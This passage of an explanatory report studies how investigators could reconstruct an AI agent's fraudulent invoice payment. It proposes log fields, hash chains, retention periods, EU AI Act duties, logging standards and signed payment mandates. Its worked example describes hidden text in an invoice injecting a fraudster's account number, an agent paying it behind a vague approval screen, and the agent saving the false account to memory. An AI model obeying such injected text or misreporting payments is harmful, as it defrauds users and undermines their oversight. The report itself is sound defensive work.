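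A user who plans the fraud in advance is harder to catch because her records are genuine. She uses an anonymous address to email herself an invoice containing hidden instructions, then lets the agent read and pay it. The mail server, transcript and provider's logs will all match her story, and an expert who reruns the session will correctly find that the hidden text caused the payment. None of this shows who wrote the text. Investigators should therefore trace the sender and the receiving account, and check whether she had loosened the agent's payment limits shortly beforehand. Most hidden commands fail, so she may also have needed several attempts. Earlier sessions in which the agent read similar invoices and refused to pay would be suspicious, although an outside fraudster might also have tried more than once.

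If a court believes a liar, a bank or an innocent company pays for her fraud, and the next honest claimant meets more suspicion. If it disbelieves a victim, she may lose her money, her job or, as the subpostmasters did, her liberty. Civil courts treat these two mistakes as about equally bad, while criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free. A bank that suspects a staged fraud can therefore reasonably contest the refund on evidence too weak to convict the claimant. But it needs evidence about her in particular, such as a link to the receiving account, and not just a login record.

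## What would have to be logged to reconstruct such an incident?

The owner and her bank would have much less to argue about if the assistant had kept a good record on the day of the payment. It is safer for a developer to identify the likely disputes first and log what an investigator would need to settle them than to log everything and hope it includes the right details.

| Field | Question an investigator can answer with it |
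|---|---|
| The agent's identity, separate from the user's | Did the owner do this, or did software act through her account? |
| The permission in force | What had she allowed the agent to do that day? |
| The exact context, with the origin of each part | What did the model read, and who wrote it? |
| The model and its version | Which system would an expert have to rerun? |
| Tool calls and results | What did the agent try to do, and did it work? |
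| Links between a parent agent and its subagents | Did an order come from the owner or from another agent? |
| The screen the user saw | What did she agree to? |
| The user's response and its timing | Who answered, on which device and how quickly? |
| The action the system then executed | Did the payment match what she approved? |
| Memory changes | Could this event affect a later payment, or an earlier one have affected this? |

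The program around the model should write the log entries, because the model's own statements are unreliable. The agent also shouldn't have any tool that can edit or delete them.

### A record of the £940 payment

This invented record of variant B shortens account numbers to their last four digits. The supplier's real account ends in 2093 and the fraudster's in 4471.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identities | Account holder: the owner. Actor: the firm's invoice agent, using its own token |
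| Permission | The agent may prepare payments under £1,000, and the owner must approve each one. She chose this setting on 3 March |
| Context and origins | Item 1: the owner's message at 14:05, "Deal with this week's invoices". Item 2: the visible text of an invoice, from an outside sender's email. Item 3: invisible text in the same invoice, with account 4471. Item 4: the supplier's saved details, with account 2093, from the agent's memory |
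| Model | The provider's exact version name and settings, and the version of the assistant's own software |
| Tool calls and results | 14:06:10, read the invoice: returned items 2 and 3. 14:06:31, prepare a payment of £940 to account 4471: returned "awaiting approval" |
| Subagent | At 14:06:02 the main agent started a helper and told it to read the invoice and prepare the payment |
| Screen | "Approve the usual supplier payment? £940", with no account number. A picture of the screen from the owner's laptop |
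| Response | The screen appeared at 14:07:12. The owner pressed "approve" on her laptop at 14:07:16 |
| Execution | 14:07:18, £940 to account 4471, with the bank's reference number |
| Memory | 14:07:25, the agent replaced 2093 with 4471 as the supplier's account |

With all ten entries, an investigator could tell that the new account number came from text the owner could not see, that the agent put it into the payment order, and that the approval screen did not show it. Each entry supports a different conclusion, which she could not reach if that entry were missing.

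The record of what the screen showed is the most damaging one to lose, because without it the investigator would probably assume that the screen had displayed account 4471 to the owner. The next best record is a copy of the text that the server sent to the laptop, but a small window may have cut off part of that text.

Losing the origins can be worse than losing the text, because a reader could not tell whether the owner had written the order to pay account 4471 herself. If the text were missing, the investigator could still show that the agent entered the wrong account, but not whether somebody had attacked it or it had made a mistake. The labels also have to stay tied to the records they name, since "item 3" alone doesn't identify a record.

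Without a separate identity for the agent, every log line would carry the owner's name, and she would seem to have both prepared and approved the payment. If the subagent entry were missing, the helper's transcript might begin with an order from the "user" to prepare a payment, as OpenClaw's transcripts do. In either case, the investigator could not conclude that software chose the account.

The permission entry matters most if the dispute reaches agency or payment law, because it shows that the owner had reserved the right to approve each payment. Without it, the bank could suggest that she had told the agent to pay whatever account an invoice listed. The assistant's settings page would not help much, because it shows only the current settings, which may have changed since the payment.

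If the tool calls were missing, the record would contain an invoice and a payment, but an investigator couldn't tell whether the agent had entered the number or the owner had corrected the form herself. If the execution entry were missing, the investigator would know what the owner approved but not what the bank received, and software between her and the bank can change an order. If the owner's response were missing, nobody could show that she had approved anything. The timing of her response is less useful, since a victim and an accomplice might both approve within four seconds.

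The model's version and the memory entry would hardly affect the dispute with the bank. Without the version, an expert could not rerun the session properly, and the owner would find it harder to prove that the builder had used a model with a known weakness. Even if the version is known, the test is possible only while the provider still offers that model. An investigator could explain the first loss without the memory entry, but would miss that the agent has saved the fraudster's account as the supplier's. Next month's payment would then go to the same account, even if the invoice contained no hidden text.

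### Making later edits detectable

The bank can object that somebody edited the record after the event. Developers can make such edits detectable with a hash chain, which gives every entry a code that also depends on all the entries before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is a hash function, record i is the entry at position i in the log, and h(i) is its code. The system works through the log in order:

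1. It starts from a fixed value, h(0), which anyone can look up.
2. It joins h(0) to the first entry and calculates h(1) from the two together.
3. It joins h(1) to the second entry and calculates h(2), and continues in the same way.
4. To check the log later, an investigator repeats the calculation from the beginning and compares her codes with the original ones.

Suppose the assistant's builder, worried about a claim, changes the log to show that the approval screen displayed account 4471. The codes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

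| Entry | Original code | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent prepares the payment | 8c1e | 8c1e |
| 2. The screen describes the payment | 52af | d907 |
| 3. The owner approves | e36b | 1f4c |
| 4. The bank accepts the order | 07d9 | ba25 |

Editing the second entry changes that entry's code and every code after it. If the builder leaves the old codes in place, they will not match the ones the investigator calculates. But the builder controls the whole log and can recalculate all the codes in well under a second, making the chain consistent again. A hash chain that only one party holds therefore proves very little against that party.

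The remedy is to give somebody else a copy of the latest code. The builder could send it to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the date and time, or email it every evening to the firm's accountant. If the accountant holds 07d9 and the builder's log now ends in ba25, somebody has changed the log. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to write a different log that ends in the same code.

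The protection starts only when the builder sends the copy to someone else. If the builder sends one code at midnight, it can until then rewrite the record of an afternoon payment or delete the newest log entries. For payments, it would be better to send a code within seconds of each approval.

A chain with an outside copy proves that nobody changed the earlier entries after that copy was made, but not that the entries were true. If faulty software copies the account number from the payment order into the entry for what the screen showed, the chain will preserve the mistake. It would also have preserved a false shortfall in the Post Office's Horizon system.

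A chain also can't show that the log is complete. An event the program never recorded has no entry and no code, so it leaves no gap. Independent records can expose some omissions. If the bank recorded a payment at 14:07:18 and the assistant's log has nothing at that time, the investigator knows something is missing.

### What it would cost to store

This rough estimate of storage assumes that the agent calls its model ten times for each invoice. The first call contains 15,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and each later call adds 1,000. At four bytes per token, the text takes up 96 kilobytes if the system stores each piece once, or about 780 kilobytes if it saves the whole context at every call. The invoice file adds 150 kilobytes, and the picture of the approval screen adds 200.

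An agent that works through a browser may need more storage because its context includes screenshots of web pages. The right-hand column is based on an assumed 30 screenshots per payment, at 300 kilobytes each. Both columns are based on the assumptions that the system stores repeated text only once and that storage costs two US cents per gigabyte per month.

| | Text, invoice and approval screen | The same, plus browser pictures |
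|---|---|---|
| One payment | 0.45 MB | 9.4 MB |
| One firm, with 480 payments a year | 0.2 GB | 4.5 GB |
| 100,000 firms | 21 TB | 453 TB |
| Monthly cost of holding a year's records for all of them | About $430 | About $9,100 |

Even the larger storage bill is about nine cents a month for each firm. The figures exclude backups, staff and searching the records, and a coding agent that runs all day would produce far more data. For payments, though, the cost of storage is not a good reason to keep no record.

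Cai and colleagues give other reasons why application logs lack detail. Developers may not foresee which steps will matter in a new kind of attack, so they never write the code to log them. Some also turn off complete logging to reduce the load on the system or protect privacy. Developers should overlook fewer steps as incidents accumulate, since they can learn from each one what they failed to log, but the privacy problem will get worse as logs become more complete.

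### Keeping private text no longer than necessary

A record detailed enough to clear the owner also contains her supplier's bank details, other people's emails and whatever else she told the assistant. British and EU data protection law requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it.

A developer could keep full records only for actions that move money, delete something or send data outside the firm, with a short entry for everything else. But a false account number that the agent saves to memory during a harmless task can misdirect a payment months later, so the full records also have to include anything the agent saves to memory, along with its source.

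The log needs the full text of each invoice, preferably encrypted. Storing only a hash would protect privacy better, but an investigator can use a hash only to check a copy she already has. If the hidden text also made the agent delete the email, she would have no copy to check.

Deleting an old entry from a hash chain would normally break every later link. Developers can avoid this by hashing each entry separately and building the chain from those hashes, which lets them delete an entry's contents and keep its hash. If the deleted details were short, however, someone could still guess them and check each guess against the hash. A British sort code and account number have 14 digits between them, and someone who knew the rest of the entry could try all the combinations on a fast computer in a few hours. Developers can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing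 it, then deleting that number along with the contents.

How long to keep the contents depends on how long people have to complain. British customers have 13 months to claim for an unauthorised payment or for APP fraud. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, so they would be useless in most such disputes, and a log kept for six months would be unavailable for more than half of the claim period. Thirteen months looks like a sensible minimum for payments, with a way to suspend deletion of a single session's logs once a dispute begins.

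### Who should hold the log

Each possible holder of the log has an interest in what it contains. An honest owner wants to preserve the hidden text, while a dishonest one might want to add some. The assistant's builder may have to pay if the log shows that it skipped an obvious check. An employer that chose the assistant might prefer evidence that an employee was careless.

No single party should therefore hold the only copy of the record. The builder could store the full record and automatically send the owner a copy, while an outsider such as a timestamping service keeps the codes used to check them. If either side then changed its copy, it would no longer match the codes. Where possible, the entries should also come from different sources, with the picture of the approval screen coming from the owner's device and the payment details from the bank. This gives the builder less opportunity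 to write a false record at the start.

A two-person firm will not arrange any of this for itself, so the builder would have to provide it by default. It would also have to decide who can read the log. Timing entries show how long each employee spends on an approval, and a manager could easily use them to measure productivity. An employer could reasonably allow access only for actual disputes and record who opened the log and why. Employees should be able to read the entries about themselves before they have to answer an accusation based on them.

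### What the EU AI Act requires

European law already requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale and during use. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers (European Commission). The German data-protection blog datenschutz-notizen calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules.

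These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

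Most consumer assistants seem to fall outside both groups. Annex III covers uses such as screening job applicants and scoring creditworthiness, but not paying a firm's invoices. The Annex I route applies mainly to AI that serves as a safety component, and the July regulation's recitals exclude systems that only provide user assistance, automation or convenience.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) could extend the logging duty to more assistants than this suggests. Under the draft, if a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's purpose and the system is high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts it. Suppose a company advertises an office assistant that can "handle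 any task" and gives sorting job applications as an example. The logging duty would then cover the whole assistant, so logs of its invoice payments might exist because the same product can rank candidates. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

Even then, the owner might not get the record she needs. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those systems must log the time of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems the article covers, the log must provide a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". A provider could plausibly comply without storing the approval screen or the origin of each piece of text.

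Articles 19 and 26 also cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control. If the assistant stores its transcripts on the owner's laptop, the provider may have no logs to keep. The firm would then count as the deployer of its high-risk assistant, so the owner herself would break the rules if she cleared its logs every Friday. A household would have no such duty, because the act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. None of the three articles gives a tricked user a right to see the logs.

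### Standards for agent logs

Developers can use existing software and standards to keep better records. OpenClaw already gives each long-running session an identifier and each run within it another, as Gruber and Hilgert describe. It can also hold a risky tool call until somebody authorises it. A log that links the approval screen to the same run would supply much of the information that is still missing.

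OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many companies use to record what their software does, has conventions for AI systems. They standardize the names of details such as the model, the agent, the conversation and each tool call, so an investigator can read logs from different products the same way. But in the versions published in 2025, recording the text of messages and the contents of tool calls is optional and off by default, because they can be large and sensitive. A developer who kept the defaults would learn that the invoice agent used its payment tool at 14:06:31, but not which account it entered. If the developer turned the text on, the log would also label the invoice as coming from a tool and the owner's message as coming from a user. That would help, but the log still wouldn't show that part of the invoice was invisible.

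OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* adapts a common format for security logs to agents. Its sample events list the agent as the actor and label it "AI Agent", which avoids the confusion that arises when an agent works under its user's name. They also include the session, the model, the tool's inputs and outputs, and a shared reference number for work that one agent passes to another.

The samples would leave important gaps in a reconstruction of the invoice fraud. None of them identifies the human user, contains an approval or gives the origin of a piece of text. One records the result of a database query only as "Query executed successfully". If the log treated the invoice in the same way, it would show that the agent had read an invoice but would omit the hidden text. Another field gives the agent's reasoning, for example "User requested customer information". In variant B, the equivalent entry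 might read "User requested payment to usual supplier", which would repeat the deception. Developers can add fields to these samples, which are only illustrations, but they often copy such examples.

OWASP's full entry on ASI09 recommends tamper-proof records of users' queries and agents' actions. In variant B, these would cover the owner's query and the payment, but not what the agent told the owner about the payment.

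OWASP's newer *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which deals with control as well as records, defines points at which a company can apply its safety rules to what an agent is doing. (Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials.) According to the launch announcement on Business Wire, these points occur whenever the agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to action, stores a memory, runs code or starts a subagent. A rule can then allow, block or change the action. Logging at each of these points would cover most of the fields in the sample record, including memory, which many logs omit.

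Because an action can be changed after the user approves it, the log must contain both the approved order and the executed one. Suppose the owner approves a payment of £940 and a company rule then reduces it to £900. If the log contains only the £900 order, she will appear to have approved an amount she never saw. The announcement's list also has no separate point for when the user sees an approval request. A developer could treat her answer as input, but would still have to save what the screen showed her.

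*Agent Control Standard*, the project's public description, promises that people will be able to trace any action to the reasoning behind it and "the originating task". In the invoice fraud, the originating task was the owner's message, "Deal with this week's invoices". A trace that stopped there would lead only to the owner, who was the victim, so the investigator also needs to trace the payment to the invoice that supplied the account number.

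### Signed payment mandates

Payment companies instead have the user sign what she approves. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a mandate is a digitally signed statement of permission. The user's device holds a secret key and uses it to calculate a signature from the exact terms. A shop or bank can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one digit of the terms.

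The protocol as launched has two main ways to approve a purchase. If the user is present, the shop signs the contents and price of the basket, and then the user signs them too. If the user will be absent, she signs a mandate in advance with conditions such as a maximum price, and the agent may buy something that meets them. A further mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present. A bank that received it would no longer mistake the agent's payment for one the user made alone.

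A valid signature settles some questions much better than a login record does:

| Claim | Does a valid signature prove it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the terms since she signed | Yes |
| Her key signed them | Yes |
| She used the key herself | Only as reliably as the device checks her fingerprint or passcode |
| She saw the terms | Only if the device displayed them before she signed |
| She knew who would really receive the money | No |
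| Nobody had deceived her | No |

If the owner's phone displays the shop's signed basket for the £700 of printer cartridges, including the fraudster's delivery address, the agent can no longer hide the details behind the words "the usual order". She has a fair chance to notice the address, and the shop can prove what she signed. But the agent may have told her that the address belongs to a new storage unit. She would then sign accurate terms because of a lie, and her signature would look the same as if she were the fraudster's accomplice.

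The other party's signature has a similar limit. The protocol's first version concentrated on card purchases, but a version for invoices would presumably have the supplier sign the bill. The fraudster could sign his own invoice, and his signature would prove that the holder of a particular key had issued it. That would help the owner only if somebody had checked whose key it was. Checking the key against the one on the supplier's previous invoices would expose the fraud, provided that the software made the comparison and told her.

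Advance mandates matter most for variant A, where the owner is absent when the money leaves her account. Suppose she has signed permission to pay "supplier invoices under £1,000". The bank can at least argue that the fraudulent payment fits those words, and her signature supports that argument more strongly than an ordinary settings page would. If a compromised agent drafted the mandate for her, it could have made the wording as broad as the fraudster needed.

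If she had instead signed a narrower mandate, to pay this supplier at the account ending in 2093, a payment to 4471 would clearly fall outside her consent. If the bank had received the mandate beforehand, it could refuse the order automatically, and if it paid anyway, it would struggle to claim that it hadn't known her limits. But she would have to sign a new mandate whenever a supplier really changed banks, and the obvious next step for the fraudster would be to have the agent ask her for one.
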